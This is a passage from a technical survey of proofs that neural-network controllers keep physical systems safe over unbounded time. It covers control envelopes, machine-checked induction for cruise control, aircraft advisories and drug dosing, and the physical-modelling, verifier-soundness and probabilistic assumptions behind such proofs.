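| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 3,002 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | timed out | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 64 | timed out | timed out | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | timed out | timed out | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The single query timed out on every larger network, while the bridge method never took more than 5.3 seconds. The bridge method proved the candidate invariant for 17 of the 18 networks and showed that the candidate was not invariant for the remaining one. The time depended more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. With exact motion, for example, the network with 2 × 512 neurons took longer than the one with 2 × 1,024 because it needed 60 splits instead of 38.

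These experiments show that the bridge lets the SMT solver work without analyzing the network, but they hardly test the solver on difficult physics. The object has no momentum and its motion is almost linear. The system also has only two state variables, so each split produces four pieces, whereas with six variables it would produce 64.

### Proving a family of safe actions first

A bridge built this way fits only one network, so a retrained network needs a new bridge. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from the physics rather than the network. Its bridge is a *control envelope*, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them. The envelope can be proved safe before any network exists.

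The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. The safety of a car that must keep a positive distance d from the car in front becomes

start → [(choose a permitted action; move)*] d > 0

where the star means "repeat any number of times". The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which uses an invariant and induction over the repetitions. Since the motion follows a differential equation, the result also covers the time between decisions.

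The tool ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about the state and the action. A network verifier must show that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state where the invariant holds. If the verifier succeeds, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the system with the network.

In their cruise-control example, the front car drives at constant speed and the rear car approaches at closing speed v. The rear car can reduce v by at most B per second and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The invariant is that the distance exceeds the stopping distance:

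d > v²/(2B)

(The paper prints ≥ instead of >. That would include a car that full braking stops at exactly d = 0, which the paper counts as a collision.) The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another rate a if enough distance remains after T seconds,

d − vT + aT²/2 > (v − aT)²/(2B)

and if the cars do not touch in between. Take the numbers of the earlier braking car, with B and T both 1 and a closing speed of 5 metres per second. At 20 metres, the car may keep its speed or even accelerate a little. At 15 metres, it must brake at more than about 0.47, and at 13 metres, at more than about 0.89. The controller that always braked at 0.8 therefore breaks the rule at 13 metres, where it does eventually crash.

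### Checking a nonlinear envelope on a network

The envelope's formula contains terms such as v², which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic:

1. It adds piecewise-linear approximations of the nonlinear conditions. For closing speeds up to 100, for example, d ≥ 50²/(2B) is enough when v ≤ 50, and d ≥ 100²/(2B) is enough when v > 50.
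2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap and sends the verifier one linear query for each.
3. If the verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which every neuron stays on the same linear piece. The network reduces to a linear formula there, so an SMT solver can check the exact nonlinear condition without analysing the neurons.

The exact check removes false alarms from the approximation, so the method can in principle settle every query for a piecewise-linear network.

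The larger of Teuber and colleagues' two cruise-control networks had four layers of 64 neurons. Mosaic took 87 seconds to show that it was unsafe. About 3% of the network's inputs led to forbidden actions, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The final network obeyed the envelope except at distances below 0.08 and closing speeds of at most 2, and the proof took 124 seconds. They suggest a backup controller that brakes fully in this region. The all-time guarantee then applies to the network and the backup together, because a trajectory might pass through that region.

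The guarantee is also limited to the operating domain, as the containment proof was. Teuber and colleagues analyse distances up to 100 and closing speeds up to 200 in either direction, and their model includes a test that discards any run leaving these ranges. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a car that falls more than 100 behind and later catches up at a speed that didn't occur in the network's training.

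Four tools for bounded-time verification did much worse on this problem, even though Teuber and colleagues gave them only 0.009% of the state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control interval. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no result in any of the configurations tried. The comparison is not quite even, because these tools had to compute the effects of the physics themselves, while VerSAILLE started with a proved envelope and invariant. But the envelope alone was not enough, since six general-purpose solvers timed out, ran out of memory or returned "unknown" when given the exact condition on the larger network.

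Another experiment shows why such a proof is worth having. A network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind for 30,000 test steps without crashing. Mosaic nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. A crash required a particular sequence of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced.

### Vertical advisories for aircraft

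Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, a simplified relative of the ACAS X systems. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network makes the next decision. The envelope and invariant came from an earlier proof about aircraft in differential dynamic logic. The analysis covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and times to a possible collision between 6 and 40 seconds, with the intruder in level flight:

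| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
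| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The regions in the table cover every violation in the analysed range, so engineers could use them for retraining or to decide when a backup should take over. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the approximation alone raised false alarms.

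The two proofs have no time limit, but they do not make the whole system safe. After "do not climb", the next advisory may be to climb, and a network that failed the check then makes the following decision. As in any system that switches among controllers, the induction holds only if every controller passes. Following the earlier proof, Teuber and colleagues also leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the check would not catch a network that wrongly gave it before a collision. For intruders that climb or descend, they found counterexamples even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

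### A machine-checked induction

VerSAILLE includes a general theorem that the two halves can be combined, but Daggitt and colleagues point out that its users still join the results of KeYmaera X and the network verifier by hand. A mistake in copying a formula or scaling the network's inputs could leave two correct proofs about slightly different systems. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language that reduces this risk. An engineer states the required property of the network once, and the software translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and code for a theorem prover. The theorem prover then proves that any function with this property keeps the system safe.

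Their example is the car in a crosswind. The car is y metres from the middle of a road that extends 3 metres to each side. It has sideways velocity v, the wind pushes it at speed w, and its last sensor reading was s. At each step:

- the wind changes to w⁺ = w + g, with g between −1 and 1
- the car moves to y⁺ = y + v + w⁺
- the sensor reads s⁺, which is within 0.25 of y⁺
- the network changes the velocity to v⁺ = v + π(s⁺, s)

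The property required of the network is that

|π(s⁺, s) + 2s⁺ − s| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. Being on the road is not an inductive invariant, because a car near the edge may be moving towards it. A stronger invariant adds that s is within 0.25 of y and that |y + v + w| < 2. The inductive step then takes two calculations:

1. The next position is y⁺ = (y + v + w) + g, so |y⁺| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road.
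2. Since v + w⁺ = y⁺ − y, the new sum y⁺ + v⁺ + w⁺ equals 2y⁺ − y + π(s⁺, s). By the network's property, this differs by less than 1.25 from −2(s⁺ − y⁺) + (s − y), which is at most 0.5 + 0.25 in size. The new sum is therefore below 2 in size.

The wind and the velocity may each grow without limit, as long as they nearly cancel. The margins add up exactly, so the proof would fail with a slightly less accurate sensor unless the network met a stricter property.

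The 2022 version used the theorem prover Agda and a network with over 20,000 nodes, which the paper calls "complete overkill". Earlier proofs of this kind had represented networks of 10 or 20 nodes inside the prover. Vehicle keeps the network in a separate file and gives the prover only the property proved about it, so the network's size affects only Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues have since repeated the proof in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

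Only the physics half of the proof is fully machine-checked. The theorem provers accept Marabou's result as an assumption, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the theorem. Daggitt and colleagues hope to have verifiers output proofs that the theorem provers can check.

### Induction over doses of a drug

*Vancomycert* applies this approach to a controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives. (C with a subscript or arguments is a concentration here, not the unsafe set.)

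After a single dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to one peak and then falls. The exponentials are beyond Marabou, but the peak is simply proportional to the dose. If K is the peak produced by one unit of the drug, the network only has to satisfy

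c + K·dose ≤ C_safe

for every current concentration c up to the limit. This is linear in the network's input and output. In the specification that Daggitt and colleagues exported to Rocq, the limit is 30 and K is about 0.0415, so a patient with a concentration of 20 may receive at most about 240 units.

The Rocq proof uses induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until a new dose is given, and is c at that moment. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least the time to the peak, so the drug from all earlier doses is already declining and together contributes at most c from then on. The new dose adds at most K times its size, and the network's property keeps the total within the limit until the next dose.

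The interval must be long enough for the body to absorb the drug. Unabsorbed drug acts like a vehicle's momentum, because the concentration will keep rising even if the controller does nothing. If the interval is long enough, the controller needs only the current concentration.

The formula adds up the drug left over from all earlier doses but omits any drug that was in the blood before treatment began. The starting concentration determines only the first dose. Suppose the limit is 30, the patient starts at 20, and 10 of this remains when the second dose is due, along with 5 from the first dose. The model gives the network a concentration of 5, so the network may choose a dose that peaks at 25, although the blood already contains 15. The theorem therefore gives the intended guarantee only for patients who start with no drug in their blood. Adding a declining term for the initial drug to the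 sum looks like an easy fix, since the same induction would still work.

In the model, elimination is proportional to concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly and their sum provides no safety margin. *Vancomycert* describes the sum as an over-approximation because the body eliminates drugs faster at higher concentrations, but the model already accounts for this.

The patient model is also very simple. It treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes oral doses, although hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The exported values barely test accumulation, because less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due. Near the limit, the specification requires only that the dose be below a small threshold, and the proof counts such a dose as zero, so a real device would have to withhold it. The network's medical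 performance is untested, and a controller that never gave any drug would also satisfy the theorem.

### Where the invariant comes from

In all these cases, a person supplied the invariant. Zhou and Tripakis drew a rectangle just inside the safe region, the cruise-control proof uses the formula for stopping distance, and the drug proof relies on a known fact about how concentrations peak. A wrong guess is not dangerous, because one of the checks will fail. But someone has to understand the system well enough to guess well, and a walking robot or a car in city traffic may have no simple formula to start from.

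Other tools could do part of this work. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues finds inputs that keep the system in an invariant set, and these inputs form a kind of control envelope. A network verifier could check whether a given network always chooses one of them.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) divides a system into components, infers formulas that connect them, and then finds an inductive invariant for each component separately. The component invariants together form an invariant for the whole system. The paper's example is a protocol that computers use to agree whether to complete a transaction, and it involves no neural network or physical motion. A language model could also propose invariants, as in the work of Cao and colleagues, since the checks would reject incorrect ones.

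Even when people write the proof by hand, they may not have to redo it often. The Rocq proof for the drug controller takes about 1,200 lines, but it applies to any network with the required property and any positive, unequal values of kₐ and kₑ. After retraining, or for a patient with different values, only the network check has to run again. This approach suits systems whose physics is well understood and whose networks change often.

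## What the proof assumes about the physical system

Every proof so far is about a model. In the simplest model, the state is defined only at whole time steps, f describes the physics exactly, the network receives the true state, and computers don't round numbers. Real machines violate all of these assumptions. Each violation has a remedy, but most remedies reduce the margin by which the check passes.

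### Between samples

Let the obstacle be C = [−1, 1], and suppose a system's state alternates between 2 and −2 at each step. The set {−2, 2} is positively invariant and lies outside C, so the induction proves that no sampled state is ever in C. But a vehicle that moves continuously between 2 and −2 drives through the obstacle at every step.

Song and colleagues set out a remedy for controllers that hold each command constant until the next sample:

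1. Find a set S that is invariant for the sampled system.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the commands over S.
3. From these bounds and the physics, work out a set D that contains every possible displacement from the last sample before the next one.
4. Check that no state in S plus a displacement in D lies in C.

The system in the example can move up to 4 units from its last sample, so line 4 covers everything from −6 to 6 and the check correctly fails.

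Song and colleagues add that one can skip the enlargement in practice if the sampling period is short enough, because D shrinks to nothing as the period approaches zero. But the displacement is not zero for any actual period, and a car at 30 metres per second sampled 100 times a second moves 30 centimetres between samples. Skipping the enlargement is safe only if S is farther from C than the system can move between samples, and showing this amounts to doing line 4.

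The containment check can instead use an enlarged C. Every instant is within half a period of some sample, so if the system moves at most m units per period, it can't enter C unless some sample is within m/2 of C. A containment proof for C enlarged by m/2 on every side therefore covers all times. In the example, the enlarged set is [−3, 3], which contains the starting state 2, so the proof no longer applies. In Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu model, covering the second between checks at the highest closing speed would add 1,200 feet to the 500-foot radius of the unsafe circle.

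Sampling more often reduces the enlargement, but it also reduces the margin of the one-step check. If the robot beside the parked cars updates its sideways velocity ten times a second, a step that starts at the edge of C moves it only 5 centimetres from that edge instead of half a metre.

A theorem prover that handles differential equations can avoid the enlargement by proving safety at every instant of each control cycle, as in the cruise-control proof. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) does this for a vehicle whose cycles vary in length between T/2 and T. This approach requires someone to supply a proof about the differential equation.

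The model may also be wrong at the sampling times themselves. Many simulators use Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant during a step. A car braking from 5 m/s at 1 m/s² travels 4.5 metres in the first second, but Euler's method gives 5. Overestimating the distance is safe if the car is heading towards a wall, but if the car is accelerating towards the wall, the method underestimates the distance, which is unsafe. The error in position over one step is at most half the largest acceleration times the square of the step length, and an engineer can treat it as a disturbance.

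### Model error and disturbances

Wind, worn tyres and an inaccurate model all affect the proof in the same way, because the next state is no longer exactly f(x). If it can differ from f(x) by up to r, the earlier check with a margin for rounding errors works here too, with C_r standing for C enlarged by r on every side:

P̄(C_r) ⊆ C

For the robot, C_r contains all clearances up to r, so 0.75x + 0.5 ≤ r gives

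x ≤ (r − 0.5)/0.75

Each extra centimetre of disturbance moves the edge of this set outward by 1⅓ centimetres, because f brings states closer together, so working backward spreads them apart. At r = 0.5, the robot's full margin, the edge reaches zero.

The bound r only has to cover the error of a single step, because the inductive step covers every state outside C, including those that earlier errors produced. In a long simulation, by contrast, model errors can build up.

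*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives an unbounded-time guarantee for a car on a straight highway whose reaction time and braking power may vary within bounds as it drives. The proof has to allow for the worst values, so the braking car from the earlier example, travelling at 5 metres per second, needs room for its stopping distance under its weakest braking, plus 2.5 metres if it can take up to half a second to react.

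A system with no margin, like the creeping network, fails the check for every positive r. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) studies *robust safety*, meaning safety that survives arbitrarily small perturbations. It shows that differential dynamic logic can prove every true robust safety statement for polynomial differential equations over a bounded time. The time bound matters because the margin can shrink toward zero as time passes. In continuous time, the creeping system that starts at 3 is still 2e^(−T/2) units from the obstacle after T seconds, so it is robustly safe for any fixed T, but no single margin works for every T.

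Justifying the error bound r is often the hardest part. Test drives show the largest error so far, but larger errors may be possible. If the error changes slowly enough from one state to the next, measurements on a grid of states, plus an allowance for the gaps between them, give a valid bound. That bound holds only for conditions like those of the measurements, so one measured on dry roads does not apply on ice.

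### Acting on an estimate

A controller usually receives an estimate of the state. Lin and colleagues, whose value functions assume a fixed controller, fold the sensor and the estimator into the closed loop. If the estimate is x + e, with e within known bounds, the system follows

x′ = f(x, π(x + e), d)

where π is the controller and d is a disturbance. The estimation error e then acts as another disturbance, and the value function assumes the worst e at every instant.

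The same substitution works for the one-step check. The robot's next clearance is x + π(x + e), so the measurement error e affects the motion only through the network, which scales it down to a quarter or a half of its size. The check passes for measurement errors of up to 2 metres, four times the 0.5 metres of wheel slip it allows. But both kinds of error use up the same margin, so if the measurement can be off by 1 metre, the check allows only 0.25 metres of slip.

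In Lin and colleagues' first test case, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering commands. Lin and colleagues set the bounds on e to cover a given share of the network's errors on simulated images. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. With 99.7% coverage, the original steering formula was unsafe, but versions with different weights on position and heading were still safe. Too much weight on position made the aircraft overcorrect, and too much weight on heading let it drift off the runway while it appeared aligned.

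The proof does not cover the errors on about one image in 300 (0.32%), so it does not apply to a run that includes such an image. A single large error would not necessarily cause a failure, though, because the proof allows for the worst covered error at every instant.

The second test case is a rover that drives at night and estimates its position from a camera. The possible error in this estimate grows by 0.1 metres along each axis for every second the headlights are off. α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the commands of the rover's neural controller, and computing the value function took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state with a conventional controller. These missed many unsafe states, presumably because random errors rarely combine in the worst way. Lin and colleagues used the value functions to work out how long the rover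 can safely drive in the dark from each state, so that it switches on its lights only when necessary.

In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV, a tool that propagates sets, produced unsafe tubes with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those from the other method, and the ratio grew with the horizon. The tighter tubes require a grid over the state space, and none of these guarantees extends beyond 20 seconds.

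### When the verifier is wrong

The proof also relies on the verifier's answer, which can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 of these; NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one and solved 3,164 problems. These counts combine different kinds of mistake, and only a false report that a property holds can make an unsafe system appear safe.

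False proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most of the difficult problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs and correct ones at most others, so that ordinary searches would miss the errors. In the version for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, cersyve, tests the inductive step. It combines the controller, dynamics and safety certificate into a single network, and the verifier must check whether the certified set is forward invariant.

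Ladner and colleagues also changed the rules for borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Now the input must meet the constraints exactly. If the output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. A good competition record is therefore weak evidence about a containment that holds by a margin of less than 0.0001.

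*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that uses directed rounding to keep its bounds valid. This mode doesn't run on graphics processors, and users can switch it off for speed. Even with directed rounding, the bounds apply only to the mathematical network, and Szász and colleagues showed that the program on the vehicle can behave differently. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative whose rounding errors have a known bound.

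Another approach also verifies the program. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first proves an invariant in exact arithmetic, then bounds the rounding error in each variable and shows that the rounded state still lies in an invariant ellipsoid. *TorchLean* (2026) defines floating-point arithmetic explicitly in Lean and also uses Lean to check CROWN-style bounds for a neural controller and its Lyapunov function.

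### Small failure probabilities add up

The induction requires every step to be safe with certainty. Suppose instead that each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, given that none has happened yet. At 10 steps a second, a day has 864,000 steps, so the chance of getting through it without a failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^864,000 ≈ 0.42

The chance of failure is about 58% in a day and 99.8% in a week. To keep the daily risk to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about one in 86 million.

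Zhi and colleagues first look for a barrier function that satisfies its conditions for every possible value of the noise, which proves safety with certainty. If they can't find one, they look for a function B with these properties:

- B is never negative, and it is at least 1 throughout C.
- From any state outside C, the *expected* value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

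A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The chance that the system ever enters C from x₀ is then at most B(x₀). The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with B(x₀) pounds, plays games with no expected profit and stops on reaching 1 pound. Her expected final wealth is at most B(x₀) and at least the probability that she reaches 1 pound, so that probability is at most B(x₀).

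For example, suppose a robot is n steps from a wall, and each second it moves one step away with probability 2/3 or one step closer with probability 1/3. Let B = (1/2)ⁿ. Its expected next value is

(2/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ

so a robot that starts 10 steps away has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of *ever* hitting the wall. This works because the danger fades as the robot moves away. If every state has the same one-in-a-million chance of failure, the system eventually fails with certainty, so B(x₀) must be at least 1 and the bound is useless. A system that has to stay near an obstacle needs a set of safe states that the noise cannot push it out of.

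Zhi and colleagues also weaken the second condition:

| Change in the expected value of B | Chance of staying safe is at least | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| never rises | 1 − B(x₀) | unbounded |
| rises by at most c per step | 1 − B(x₀) − cT | T steps |
| rises by at most c per step, but never over k steps | 1 − kB(x₀) − k(k − 1)c/2 | unbounded |

The last row gives the k-inductive version. For k = 2, the values of B at even times form one supermartingale and those at odd times form another. The first starts at B(x₀), and the second starts at no more than B(x₀) + c on average. The chance that either reaches 1 is therefore at most 2B(x₀) + c. With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the system is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 97.9%, compared with 99% from an ordinary certificate with the same B(x₀).

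In tests with noisy sensor readings, the 2-step version of the stricter, noise-proof certificate proved a cart-pole and TORA safe at noise levels where the search for a one-step certificate had failed. At higher noise levels, Zhi and colleagues reported probability bounds averaged over 10,000 starting states, so the guarantee for a particular starting state may be lower.

They also give a bound that changes exponentially with the horizon. If the expected next value of B from any state outside C is at most B/a + b, they conclude that the chance of staying safe for T steps is at least

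1 − K + (K − B(x₀))/aᵀ, where K = ab/(a − 1)

The theorem is false as stated. For the system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step, let B be 0 outside C and 1 inside. The conditions hold with a = 2 and b = 10⁻⁶, and the formula gives at least a 99.9998% chance of safety over any horizon, although the system has a 58% chance of failing within a day. The formula in effect allows B to shrink again after the system has entered C, even though a collision cannot be undone. When a is greater than 1, adding the condition ab ≥ a − 1 corrects the theorem. With a = 1/(1 − 10⁻⁶), the corrected version gives exactly the system's 42% chance of avoiding failure for a day. The published experiments did not reveal the error because their bounds were consistent with the simulations.

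### Networks with random weights

A *Bayesian neural network* draws its weights at random from distributions learned in training, which lets it represent uncertainty. These distributions are usually Gaussian and have no upper or lower limit, so there is normally some chance of a dangerous command. To rule this out, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reject any weights too far from their means and prove that a set of safe states is invariant for every combination of the remaining weights. A second neural network, retrained on counterexamples, represents the invariant set.

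The method was tested on an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. With fixed weights in the first layer, it proved all three safe for the remaining weights up to two standard deviations from their means, in 40 to 760 seconds. With random weights in every layer, the limit fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations. Restricting the weights to these ranges may remove much of the uncertainty the network is meant to represent. If a network has 100 independent Gaussian weights, all of them lie within two standard deviations of their means in only about 1% of draws.

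### Random forces in continuous time

A *stochastic differential equation* describes continuous motion under continual random disturbances. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, certify such systems with a neural network V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least β throughout C. Outside C and the goal, the expected rate of change of V must be negative. The system then reaches the goal before entering C with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so a 95% guarantee needs β = 20. The guarantee applies only until the system reaches the goal, so safety after that needs a separate proof.

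The expected rate of change of V depends on its second derivatives, because disturbances of equal size in opposite directions raise the average of a function that curves upward. V must therefore be smooth, which rules out ReLU networks. Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and train V until bounds on every cell satisfy the conditions. For one family of test systems, this took 14 seconds with two state variables and about 32 hours with five.

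For a ten-variable system, they instead checked the conditions at a million random states, which took 94 seconds, and obtained a reach-avoid probability above 99.999%. However, their theorem gives near-certainty only that the conditions hold outside a region containing at most about 0.006% to 0.013% of the sampling distribution. The safety probability follows only if the conditions also hold inside that region. Even a very small region can matter if most trajectories pass through it.
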